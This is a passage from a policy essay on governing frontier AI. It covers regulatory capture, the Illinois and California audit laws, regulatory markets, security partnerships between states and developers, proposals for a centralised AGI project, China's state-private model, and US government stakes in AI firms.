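Leung argued that even a firm interested only in profit would have reason to act early, because badly designed regulation is expensive. In biotechnology, for example, export controls and blanket bans on some products had cost companies sales. A firm that wants to forestall such rules has to deal with the harm that would prompt them. It can also lose customers and employees if it offends the public, as Google, Amazon and Microsoft had recently discovered.

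She gave the example of companies that make DNA to order. They began screening orders on their own initiative, to catch customers who might want a sequence for malicious purposes, and a couple of years later screening became US government policy. But the guidance that the Department of Health and Human Services published in 2010 was voluntary, so a company could still save money by skipping the checks, and its competitors could not force it to screen.

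Leung said that firms needed to lead but would not be enough on their own. They cannot pass laws, and outside organisations are often better at monitoring them. Public pressure fails if it does not affect a company's profits. When a questioner asked why firms had not fixed biased algorithms, she suggested that they had not faced enough pressure, partly because people disagreed about how to measure fairness. She had no answer for what the public could do if a laboratory governed badly, which she called "a problem that I haven't figured out how to solve".

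### How her premises fared in 2026

Her complaint about slow laws has held up well. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay from the legal research organisation LawAI, gives the example of SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base version. That figure leaves out the cost of earlier experiments, but if SB 1047 had become law, correcting its threshold would have required a new bill.

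Governments' lack of AI expertise now looks more like a choice. UK AISI's work on OpenAI's safeguards shows that a state can hire people who understand frontier models, but the United States left its own testing centre with a flat budget and no permanent head.

Firms still know more than officials, but they do not automatically know what their own models are doing. OpenAI, for example, was slow to discover the Australian break-in. Firms' global reach has also turned out to depend on the US government, which can use export controls to take a model offline.

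Early action by firms has shaped the law, as Leung predicted. Winter and Bullock point out that the frontier safety laws of California and New York essentially require documents similar to those developers were already writing voluntarily. But acting early did not spare Anthropic a damaging fight with the Pentagon. Leung assumed that a government would want firms to be more careful than they would otherwise be, so a careful firm could expect to be left alone. The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions than Anthropic did, and treated the company's own rules as a reason to exclude it.

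Public pressure has proved less durable than she hoped. After employees protested against a Pentagon contract, Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that pledge in February 2025.

### Legitimacy and regulatory capture

A firm may govern competently and still have no right to decide for the public. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares essays about the future of AI that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei published in 2024. Although their companies differ, both essays present AGI as historically inevitable and the firms building it as indispensable to a good outcome. Barkett worries that such firms gain authority over everyone's future without the formal accountability that binds a state. Barkett acknowledges that two essays cannot show whether readers accept this authority.

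Leung replied that people might reasonably trade some democracy for faster and better-designed rules. That trade is easier to defend for a few early years than permanently, and a firm that leads at first may be hard to displace later. A better reply is that elected governments also abuse their power, as Judge Lin found in Anthropic's case. Elections also do not solve the problem for foreigners, since a user in Kenya can vote for neither OpenAI's directors nor the American president.

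The objection is much weaker if legislatures decide how much risk the public should bear and firms decide how to stay within that limit. For example, a law might forbid releasing a model that gives expert help with biological weapons, but let the developer choose between filtering the training data and blocking such answers.

But the industry may also influence the legislature. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the industry it oversees rather than the public. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain the rules they want because they care more about them than anyone else does. Suppose a safety rule would cost five developers $200 million each and benefit 100 million people by $20 each. Its benefits would total $2 billion, twice its cost. Each developer could still gain by spending many millions to defeat it,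 but no one who benefits would have a financial reason to spend more than $20 defending it.

OpenAI disclosed spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, almost seven times as much as in 2023, but spending is weak evidence of success. Perrigo (2023) offered stronger evidence in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. He reported that OpenAI had urged European officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk, and that the draft that European lawmakers later approved did not do so. But other companies had lobbied for the same thing, and lawmakers may simply have found the argument convincing.

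*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei et al., 2024) is based on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how the industry gains influence. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials discuss, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. The experts mainly feared that regulatory capture would lead to missing, weak or lopsided rules. Illinois governor JB Pritzker, signing his state's AI law, said that many in Washington were "captive to special interests", according to the Daily Herald. Pritzker is a political opponent of the administration, and his accusation is not in itself evidence of capture.

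People also move between AI firms and government. Leung worked on governance at OpenAI after her talk and later became UK AISI's chief technology officer. Caroline Zier went from the Pentagon to leading OpenAI's work on limits to military use. These moves spread expertise, but an official who hopes for a job at a company may treat that company leniently.

Studies of other agencies support both views. Tabakovic and Wollmann's *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan and colleagues, 2015) found that government lawyers who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher in their cases, perhaps because winning showed their skill. The results may differ because law firms want to hire formidable lawyers, while companies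 applying for patents want them granted. An AI tester hoping to join a developer could face either incentive, depending on whether the developer values finding faults or getting quick approval.

Waiting periods between jobs, published records of meetings and several sources of technical advice can limit the industry's influence without keeping its experts out. Officials can also have people outside both the firm and the government do the checking.

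### Standards and private auditors

The law can state a goal and let a technical standard fill in the details. A firm that follows the standard can then more easily prove that it met the goal, and experts can revise the standard without waiting for the legislature. The European Union uses a version of this for general-purpose AI. Its Code of Practice asks developers for a detailed safety framework and a separate report on how each model complies with that framework. But large companies have the most engineers to send to drafting meetings, so they may write a standard that suits them.

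Private auditors can check the results, but a firm that chooses and pays its auditor can also replace a strict one. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on this problem with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the normal system, each plant hired its own auditor, and the auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors by lot, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

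Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, requires them to:

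- file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency from 2027 and pay a share of the cost of running the law;
- publish and follow a safety framework from 2028, covering catastrophic risks, the security of model files and the use of models inside the company;
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 to check compliance with these framework and reporting duties;
- report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury;
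- send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule.

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, the same amounts as in New York.

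The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may restrict copying and note-taking to protect its secrets. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. State officials can request the report, but they also receive a redacted version.

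These safeguards are incomplete compared with those in the Gujarat experiment. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and no state official has to recheck the auditor's work. The Senate's text also does not define "financial interest", so a firm that earned most of its income from one developer might qualify as independent.

The audit also largely checks whether a developer has kept its own promises. The statute lists the topics a framework must address, but the developer decides how much risk is acceptable and what to do about it. Because a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, a cautious lawyer might advise it to promise as little as possible. Publication discourages this, since customers and journalists can compare developers' frameworks.

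Lawyers disagree about how the state laws fit together. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as a de facto national standard, while Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. The main duties overlap, but only Illinois requires an audit. A developer is unlikely to build a separate model for one state, so the strictest law may shape its practice everywhere. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal rule instead of its own law if the federal rule were at least as strict on incident reporting and audits. The White House Accord would be unlikely to qualify because it imposes no legal duty.

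California has focused on the auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September, including SB 813. Its final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Applicants must show technical competence, explain their methods and manage conflicts of interest. The agency must also write procedures for suspending organisations that misreport their findings or lose their independence. Designated organisations report on their methods and funding every year.

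SB 813 lets developers choose whether to hire such an organisation or undergo an audit. They have some reason to buy an audit, because it can count as evidence if someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, although it does not settle the case. The law also creates working groups that must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These groups give competitors a state-run place to discuss safety standards, but the law grants no antitrust exemption.

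An earlier draft would have gone further by creating a state commission to publish both minimum and advanced safety standards, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Lobbying, cost or doubts about adding another agency could each explain why the commission was dropped.

The other law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* summarises a March 2026 version of the bill, which would have required auditors to enrol, banned conflicts of interest and unauthorised disclosure of information, and had the Government Operations Agency handle reports of misconduct.

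Illinois requires an audit but does not license the auditors. California will vet auditors, but SB 813 does not require anyone to hire them. A developer could use an organisation designated in California for its Illinois audit.

### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments make AI companies buy oversight from licensed private regulators. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators devise their own rules and monitoring methods, and the government licenses those whose methods appear able to achieve that outcome. Each AI company must choose a licensed regulator and follow its rules. The government checks the regulators' results and can withdraw their licences.

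The proposal is meant to combine the speed and expertise that Leung saw in firms with the authority of a state. Private regulators can pay higher salaries than a ministry can. They also have a reason to invent cheaper and better tests, because companies will prefer a regulator that wastes less of their time, but companies may also prefer one that overlooks their faults.

A private regulator is less likely to give in to this temptation if its licence is valuable. Suppose leniency would win it a client worth $10 million, and its licence is worth $50 million. If losing the licence is the only penalty, leniency pays unless the government is more than 20 percent likely to notice and withdraw the licence. The problem is worse in frontier AI because there are so few clients. If five developers shared three regulators, losing one client could cost a regulator half its income.

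Outcomes are also hard to measure when the danger is a rare catastrophe. A government can count car accidents, but years without an AI disaster would not show whether a private regulator was careful or lucky. The government would have to judge the regulator by other signs, such as how many planted faults its testers find.

| Arrangement | Who writes the detailed rules | Who checks | Who can punish |
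|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The developers | An auditor the developer chooses | Nobody |
| Illinois SB 315 | Each developer, on topics the statute lists | An auditor the developer chooses | The state attorney general |
| California SB 813 | A state agency, for auditors only | A designated auditor, if a developer hires one | The agency can suspend the auditor |
| Regulatory market | A licensed private regulator | The same private regulator | The regulator and the state |

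Winter and Bullock support private governance in principle, but they stress that a regulatory market needs a highly competent and well-funded government office to supervise the regulators. The market therefore lets a government employ fewer experts, but the government still needs some who can assess AI models. Without them, it will find it hard to judge the people who say a model is safe.

### What business and civil society can do

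Buyers, insurers and unions can also influence developers. In the June 2026 RAND study, Cibralic and colleagues looked for actions such groups could take under existing law and market conditions. They used a literature review, interviews and tabletop exercises to develop three roles for organisations outside government.

Companies that build or use AI should manage its technical and operational risks. Frontier developers, cloud providers and companies using AI for high-risk purposes should have a separate risk department, a formal route for raising concerns with senior managers, and a safety case (a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use). Smaller companies could start by making an executive responsible, listing their uses of AI, sorting them by risk and making sure a person can override important decisions.

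Large buyers, investors and insurers should reward careful developers. A hospital group could demand evidence of testing before it signs a contract, or an insurer could charge less to cover a well-tested system. Employers, unions, charities and professional bodies should help workers retrain and give the public reliable information about AI.

The study gives organisations a practical starting point, but its interviewees came from business and civil society and may overestimate what those two sectors can achieve. *Beyond Regulation*, a commentary that appears to discuss the same study, argues that it relies too heavily on voluntary corporate governance and on companies that use AI rather than develop it. This criticism is partly valid for frontier risks, because a hospital can refuse to buy a model but cannot see how the developer uses it internally. Buyers may also press developers in the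 wrong direction, as the Pentagon did.

Experts already doubted that Washington would act. For RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, 24 American specialists rated 11 categories of legal and policy measures over three rounds in early 2025. They grew more sceptical as the rounds went on, and the findings suggested that progress might depend on states and voluntary measures. That has been the pattern so far, with new laws in Illinois and California and a voluntary accord in Washington.

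### Building state capacity first

Leung and the LawAI researchers Winter and Bullock all start from the premise that the state is weak. Leung concluded that firms should lead, while Winter and Bullock want to make the state stronger. They propose "radical optionality", which means avoiding heavy regulation for now while quickly building the institutions, legal powers and sources of information that a government would need to regulate well later.

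The argument has four assumptions: transformative AI might arrive within ten years, nobody knows what it will be able to do, a technology with such military importance will need some government oversight, and building the capacity for that oversight takes years. If all four are true, a government that waits for clear evidence of danger will have to act in a hurry, with officials who do not understand the technology.

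Winter and Bullock would therefore begin with measures that place little burden on developers. They want developers to publish safety information and report more sensitive details to the federal government, and they want legal protection for employees who warn officials about serious dangers. They would also give CAISI a legal basis and more money, create a reserve of private-sector experts for emergencies, and let agencies update definitions such as "frontier model". They estimate that a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Preparing each email would have taken more work than sending it, but the cost would still have been tiny for a frontier developer.

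Winter and Bullock would let governments spend almost without limit on preparing for transformative AI. They argue that even if a measure had a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing, a small chance of making the technology's arrival go better would justify the cost. This argument holds only if a government can also rule out harm. A badly protected archive of developers' secrets, for example, could help the foreign spies it was supposed to guard against. Winter and Bullock acknowledge part of this problem when they say that state governments generally cannot handle detailed reports securely. Illinois has since decided to collect such reports on the internal use of models.

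A government that gains capacity may also be tempted to use it. Winter and Bullock respond that testing, hiring and reporting give officials knowledge but little power to punish. They chose not to recommend wider emergency powers because of the risk that a government would use them, and they cite the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as an example of that risk.

The American record in 2026 partly supports them. The government had no ordinary procedure for dealing with a dangerous model, so it fell back on export controls. But it already had CAISI, whose findings apparently had little influence. More experts will not improve such decisions if political advisers can ignore them.

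Deciding when preparation should give way to regulation is also difficult. Developers and their critics are likely to disagree about whether a danger has become clear enough, and the developers will have more of the evidence. Winter and Bullock suggest "if-then" rules, which take effect only after a specified event. Congress could require, for instance, that once a model can break into well-defended networks on its own, its developer must pass a security inspection before releasing it. An agency could adjust the test as models change. Developers would know the rule in advance, and Congress would not need to pass a new law during an emergency.

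## Joint development and state control

A government that cannot supervise AI developers well from outside can become more involved in their work. It can help a developer secure its models, buy from it, build AI with it, gather the leading developers into one project, or take them over. Each of these steps gives officials more control and makes them accountable for more of what goes wrong.

| Form | Who pays | Who owns the model | Who decides on its use | What the firm gets |
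|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security assistance | The firm, for its own defences; the state, for intelligence work | Firm | Firm | Warnings, staff vetting and tests of its defences |
| Purchase contract | The state pays a price | Firm | Both, within the contract | Revenue and a reference customer |
| Public-private partnership | Both | Usually the firm, depending on the agreement | Both, through a joint board or similar body | Shared costs, secure sites and government expertise |
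| Single centralised project | Mainly the state | The state or a body it controls | The state | Fees, access to chips and a role for its staff |
| Nationalisation | The state, through compensation | The state | The state | Compensation for its owners and release from liability |

Security assistance changes little about how a firm is run. An intelligence agency might warn a developer that a foreign service is trying to recruit one of its engineers, but the company decides how to respond. A purchase contract gives the government some say over its own use of a model, as the Pentagon's $200 million agreement with Anthropic did, while the company keeps selling the same model to other customers.

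In a public-private partnership, a state and firms share funding, work and control under an agreement. Firms sometimes contribute more than the state. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, are due to contribute more to Britain's biosecurity initiative, in credits and access, than the British government. In the United States, several leading developers have committed $2.4 billion in computing power to the Genesis Mission, a government programme for AI in science, according to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026).

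A single centralised project puts the most advanced work under state direction, but the state does not have to own the companies that take part. During the Second World War, the US government owned the plants of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plants at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Universities and companies still operate nearly all of the Energy Department's national laboratories under similar arrangements.

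Nationalisation, which transfers the firm itself to the state, would be slow and expensive in the United States. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, investors valued the company at about $2 trillion, roughly two-fifths of what the federal government collects in a year.

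### When to contract and when to run the work

*The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), by the economists Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, examines when a state should hire a contractor and when it should use its own employees. The choice matters mainly because contracts are incomplete. If a contract could cover everything, the state could demand the same service from either. In the paper's main example, a private prison, a contract can specify the number of cells and the size of the meals, but not how much restraint a guard shows in a fight.

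The manager of such a service can look for ways to cut costs, which lowers quality, and for ways to improve quality. No contract covers either kind of change. A contractor who owns the facility can cut costs without approval and keep the whole saving. To get paid for an improvement, the contractor has to renegotiate with the government, and under the model's assumptions the two split the improvement's value equally. A public employee needs approval for either change and is easier to replace. If the government would lose a fraction λ (between 0 and 1) of a change's value by replacing the employee, the employee gets only λ/2 of that change's value.

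Suppose λ is 0.5, so that the employee gets a quarter. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Possible change | Net value to society | Contractor's gain | Employee's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost cut that saves 10, lowers quality by 9 and takes effort worth 2 | 10 − 9 − 2 = −1 | 10 − 2 = 8 | (10 − 9)/4 − 2 = −1.75 |
| Improvement that raises quality by 40 and takes effort worth 15 | 40 − 15 = 25 | 40/2 − 15 = 5 | 40/4 − 15 = −5 |

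The contractor makes both changes and the employee makes neither. Society would be best off with only the improvement, but with these numbers the contractor is still the better choice, with a net gain of 24. If the improvement were worth only 20, the contractor would make only the harmful cost cut, and the employee would be the better choice. Hart and his colleagues therefore favour contractors where innovation matters and the government can limit harmful cost cuts through the contract or competition. They favour public employees where hidden cuts do great harm, and think the case for this is fairly strong in maximum-security prisons.

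Frontier AI has both features to an extreme degree. Innovation is central to it, which favours leaving development with firms, but much of what makes a model safe is hard to write into a contract. A ministry can require a certain number of tests, an encryption standard or a list of cleared staff, but it cannot easily require testers to look hard for a fault they would prefer not to find, or engineers to restrict access to a model when wider access would speed up their work.

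A hidden cost cut can also do far more harm than in the model, which assumes that a cut never destroys more value than it saves. That assumption is reasonable when officials can foresee a worse cut, because they could pay the contractor not to make it. But they might not foresee one by a frontier AI developer. If skipping a test saved a developer $10 million and created a 1 percent chance of a $100 billion disaster, the expected damage would be $1 billion.

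One response is for developers to keep building and improving models while public employees guard the model files and try to break the safeguards. This would keep the strong incentive to innovate and give the state the tasks where corner-cutting is hardest to spot.

State employees have little incentive to cut corners unless they are under pressure to hurry. NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 after a contractor's engineers warned that the cold could make a seal fail, and all seven astronauts died. A government laboratory that believed it was racing China would face the same kind of pressure, and its managers could keep safety warnings secret by classifying them.

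### Security against state attackers

The practical argument for closer union between AI firms and governments is mostly that it would help protect AI models from theft. RAND grades this protection from security level 1 to level 5, the level needed to stop a state that can spend billions of dollars on an attack. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) reported that no company had yet reached level 3, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff.

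Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI Security Priorities* that a developer could reach security level 3 in about a year and level 4, which protects against highly sophisticated attackers, in two to three years, paying for both itself. Level 5 would take at least five years and active support from national security agencies. It requires facilities at secure locations, cut off from outside networks, and counter-intelligence against infiltrators, which private companies cannot provide alone.

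Firms also have too little reason to pay for the highest security level, because most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose level 5 costs a developer $5 billion and makes theft 10 percentage points less likely. If a theft would cost the developer $20 billion and the rest of the country $100 billion, the protection is worth $2 billion to the developer and $10 billion to the rest of the country. The developer will not buy it alone, but will if the state pays a little over $3 billion of the cost. After paying that subsidy, the public still gains almost $7 billion.

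Gekker and colleagues suggest several ways for the government to share the burden of security with AI developers. The Energy Department could offer secure computing sites, since its laboratories already protect nuclear material and secrets. Government hackers could test a developer's defences using methods that private testers do not have. The government could also co-fund research, promise to buy from firms that reach a given level of security, or require the same level from all firms so that none falls behind its competitors by spending on security.

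Their evidence is expert judgement. More than 20 specialists took part in the interviews and the workshop that ranked the priorities, and individual authors then wrote the detailed proposals. Several authors work for companies that sell AI security services and would gain business from the recommendations. They disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias.

The ranking is a reason to start with limited cooperation. Participants ranked public-private partnerships sixth in importance, but did not rank them among the ten most cost-effective priorities. Sharing information about threats made both lists, and government vetting of staff in sensitive roles ranked tenth for cost-effectiveness. An agency could provide threat information and vetting as ordinary security assistance, without a joint project.

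A programme that began in 2027 would finish in 2032 at the earliest. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that many people in the industry expect AGI before the end of this decade. If they are right, level 5 would arrive too late for the first AGI systems unless developers slowed down.

Isolation also conflicts with selling access to a model. A developer can train a model in a sealed facility, but customers must be able to reach the copies they use. A state could therefore protect models in training and unreleased models to the highest standard, and accept less protection for those on sale. This argument does not require the state to own the model or decide who may use it.

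### An allied partnership

Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models jointly with companies. He expects such a project to be more legitimate, secure and peaceful, and less prone to misuse, than one led by large technology companies or a single country. The partners would start with a pilot, increase their investment as results came in, absorb the remaining frontier projects, and finally seek agreements with adversaries.

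Three other institutions would support it. Each country would regulate large training runs, an international agency would check that the national rules worked, and states outside the system could not import the most advanced chips. Firms and governments would join mainly because they need those chips. Belfield thinks control is feasible because many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. By comparison, each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide.

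The plan assumes that progress will keep depending on more computing power. GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much computation to train as GPT-2, and Belfield cites estimates that another jump of that size was possible by 2030. That jump would need tens of millions of advanced chips, five gigawatts of electricity and hundreds of billions of dollars in total investment. He acknowledges that his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made it unnecessary to concentrate so much computing power.

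So far costs have risen as he expected, but they have not forced developers to turn to governments. Four companies plan to spend more in 2026 alone than the "hundreds of billions" he had in mind for the whole build-up. This weakens the financial case for an allied project, so its appeal depends on security and legitimacy. For Britain or France, a share in the decisions would reduce the one-way dependence that the French commission warned about. Washington would have to give allies a say over systems it can already control through export rules, which an American president who sees AI as a contest to win may find hard to accept.

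### A single American project

In 2024, Congress's US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Drawing on interviews with specialists, Hastings-Woodhouse asks what would make such a project less dangerous, but takes no position on whether the government should pursue it. She suggests it might come about without formal nationalisation if the president used the Defense Production Act to direct scarce computing power to the project, which would leave rival firms independent but unable to train frontier models. She adds that the legal basis for this is contested.

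Her report proposes seven safety features:

1. Technical teams report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever training computation grows by a set factor, and whenever a model shows a listed ability.
2. Development stops at risk thresholds set in advance, and both staff and leaders can call an emergency pause.
3. A board of technical experts, with powers granted by Congress, can approve or block major decisions.
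4. Internal auditors and a separate risk team check the people who manage the risks.
5. A geopolitical unit follows rival projects and plans for crises, including theft of the model or an attempt by insiders to seize power.
6. Researchers develop ways to verify an international agreement to limit AI, such as controls built into chips.
7. The board sets limits on how far AI systems may carry out the project's own research.

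The reporting rules are the most detailed. A listed ability should trigger a report well before it would trigger a pause, so that leaders have time to think. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse points to CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence that dates from 1959. In its first year, it cut the time for critical news to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagree with a decision could stay anonymous by having someone else argue their case, and the project would have to resolve the dispute, not just record it.

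The report assumes that AGI could pose extreme risks, that nobody yet knows how hard it will be to control, and that the government would be willing to stop. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the leadership to keep the option of giving up rapid development, but a government would probably have created the project to win. A board with legal power to block a training run would be under great pressure to allow it if intelligence agencies reported that China was six months behind. The board's independence would depend on who appoints its members and whether a president can dismiss them.

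### Objections to centralisation and the replies

The most serious objection to a single project is that it could concentrate power. Anyone who wants to seize control of a country today needs soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI able to do these people's work would weaken that protection. A single project would put the best such systems under one chain of command. The D.C. Circuit's deference to the defence secretary in the Anthropic case suggests courts would be reluctant to interfere.

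Private development is also dangerous, because a company far ahead of its rivals could misuse its lead. A state project at least starts with a constitution, a legislature and elections. But a rogue company would still face a government with an army, whereas a government that also controlled the only frontier models would face no comparable opponent. Several developers, each under effective supervision, are therefore safer than a single company or ministry. If a state centralises development anyway, it can reduce the risk by giving Congress, the courts and allied governments their own access to the models and to logs of how officials use them.

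Secrecy would make this supervision harder. Classifying the work helps keep dangerous methods from foreign spies, but it also prevents outside researchers from seeing safety problems they might solve. Hastings-Woodhouse's protected channels for dissent would help people inside the project be heard, but would do little for academics who cannot see the evidence or voters deciding whether to keep funding the project. A project could publish its safety methods while keeping its training methods secret, though the two often overlap.

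A monopoly also leaves the government with no rival product to compare and no replacement if the project goes wrong, and the Pentagon had just concluded that depending on one AI model was a mistake. Defenders can reply that one project can contain several teams. The Manhattan Project pursued different methods of enriching uranium at once, and in 1952 the government opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore partly to compete with Los Alamos. But such teams still answer to the same leadership, so they are better at testing technical ideas than at questioning the project's purpose.

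Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare a national project with three alternatives. They work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that wants an international halt to frontier development. Their ratings for two of the scenarios show what they think the state would gain and lose by taking over:

| Risk | US national project | Private development with light regulation |
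|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over AI | High | High |
| Misuse by malicious actors | Low | High |
| War | High | Medium |
| Lasting authoritarian rule or other harmful lock-in | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher argue that a national project would limit who gets dangerous systems and make it possible to impose safeguards centrally, but they also expect it to lead to an arms race and a greater risk of war. These are judgements rather than measurements, and they depend partly on how the project is defined. Barnett and Scher describe one in which the United States races for unilateral control over AI worldwide, and almost any such project would look threatening to the Chinese government.

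A centralised project with a purpose other than winning the race might make the race less intense. A government that runs its country's only frontier project can keep a promise to hold back, and inspectors would have fewer sites to visit. But the government would have difficulty convincing a rival of the project's purpose, because the same data centres, staff and secrecy would be equally useful in a race.

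Firms have their own reasons to resist. Their investors paid for future profits, and foreign customers may not trust a supplier run by American officials. This is one way AI differs from the atomic bomb. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear comparisons are misdirecting AI policy. The government was the bomb's only customer, whereas frontier developers already serve thousands of large businesses. Gekker and colleagues likewise point out that in earlier partnerships the government was usually the main developer and could build in security from the start.

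A government could overcome some of this resistance by offering secure sites, chips, long contracts or protection from lawsuits. Employees would be harder to win over, because those who objected to a military project could resign and take their know-how with them.

### China as investor, regulator and buyer

Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, find a looser arrangement between the Chinese state and AI companies than Americans who favour a national project often assume. Those Americans often believe that China already has such a project, in which companies obey the state's orders. Cheng and Lim studied 15 companies that the Ministry of Science and Technory had named "AI National Champions" between 2017 and 2019, including Baidu, Tencent and Huawei. State bodies held an average of 6.17 percent of the companies' shares, and the paper's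 table shows no state equity in ten of them. Without the surveillance-camera maker Hikvision, at 41.6 percent, the average would be about 3.6 percent.

The Chinese state also gains influence over technology companies through minority stakes and political ties. A subsidiary of the state-owned phone company China Mobile bought a minority stake in the speech-recognition company iFlytek and nominates a director to iFlytek's committee on long-term strategy. State investors have also acquired "golden shares" in technology companies, including subsidiaries of Tencent and Alibaba. These may be only 1 percent of a company but can carry a veto over investments or senior appointments. The founders of Tencent, Baidu and JD.com have held seats in national political bodies.

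The central government sets goals, and local governments use subsidies, tax relief and investment funds to encourage companies to pursue them. Officials enforce some rules loosely in new fields to allow experiments, and companies help to shape the rules. The state's suppliers benefit less from government data than outsiders often suppose, because contracts and regulations restrict how they may use it. Many firms therefore develop their products with public, synthetic or proprietary data.

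Cheng and Lim give two main reasons for this restraint. Private managers can move faster than those at a state-owned enterprise, and a company without visible state owners attracts less suspicion from foreign regulators.

The study's findings show that the state does not simply command the companies, but not that the companies are independent. An executive who knows what officials want may do it without being ordered to, and outsiders cannot count such decisions. Shareholdings are a poor measure of power in China, where a company has little hope of defeating the government in court, as Anthropic partly did in California. The study also relies on public documents, its ownership figures date from December 2024, and it omits newer developers such as DeepSeek.

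China has kept several competing developers and steered them with money, minority stakes and political ties. An American project that merged the leading firms to keep up with China would therefore be more centralised than China's own system.

### Public stakes in American AI firms

The United States has begun to use some of the same tools. The government has acquired stakes in 41 companies during Trump's second term, according to a Cato Institute count in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. In August 2025 it took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel for up to $8.9 billion. It also has a golden share in U.S. Steel that lets it veto some decisions.

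These two deals show that the size of a government's stake in a company does not always match its control over it. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the government owns a tenth of Intel but has no seat on its board. The golden share gives the government power over U.S. Steel without a large investment. An AI policy meant to share the profits could follow the Intel deal, while one meant to prevent dangerous decisions would need something closer to the golden share.

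Proposals for government stakes in AI developers range from a small gift of shares to confiscation. News emerged in July 2026 that Sam Altman had discussed giving the government 5 percent of OpenAI and had suggested that other leading developers contribute similar stakes to a public fund, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*. At the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking in the autumn, the 5 percent stake would be worth $70 billion, or about $200 for each American. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Anthropic had held no such talks with the administration by July.

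Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a much larger plan in June. According to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026), companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales would pay a one-time 50 percent tax in their own shares. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote those shares to block decisions that hurt the public. Before the bill was introduced, PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes* reported that the government would also get equal representation on each company's board.

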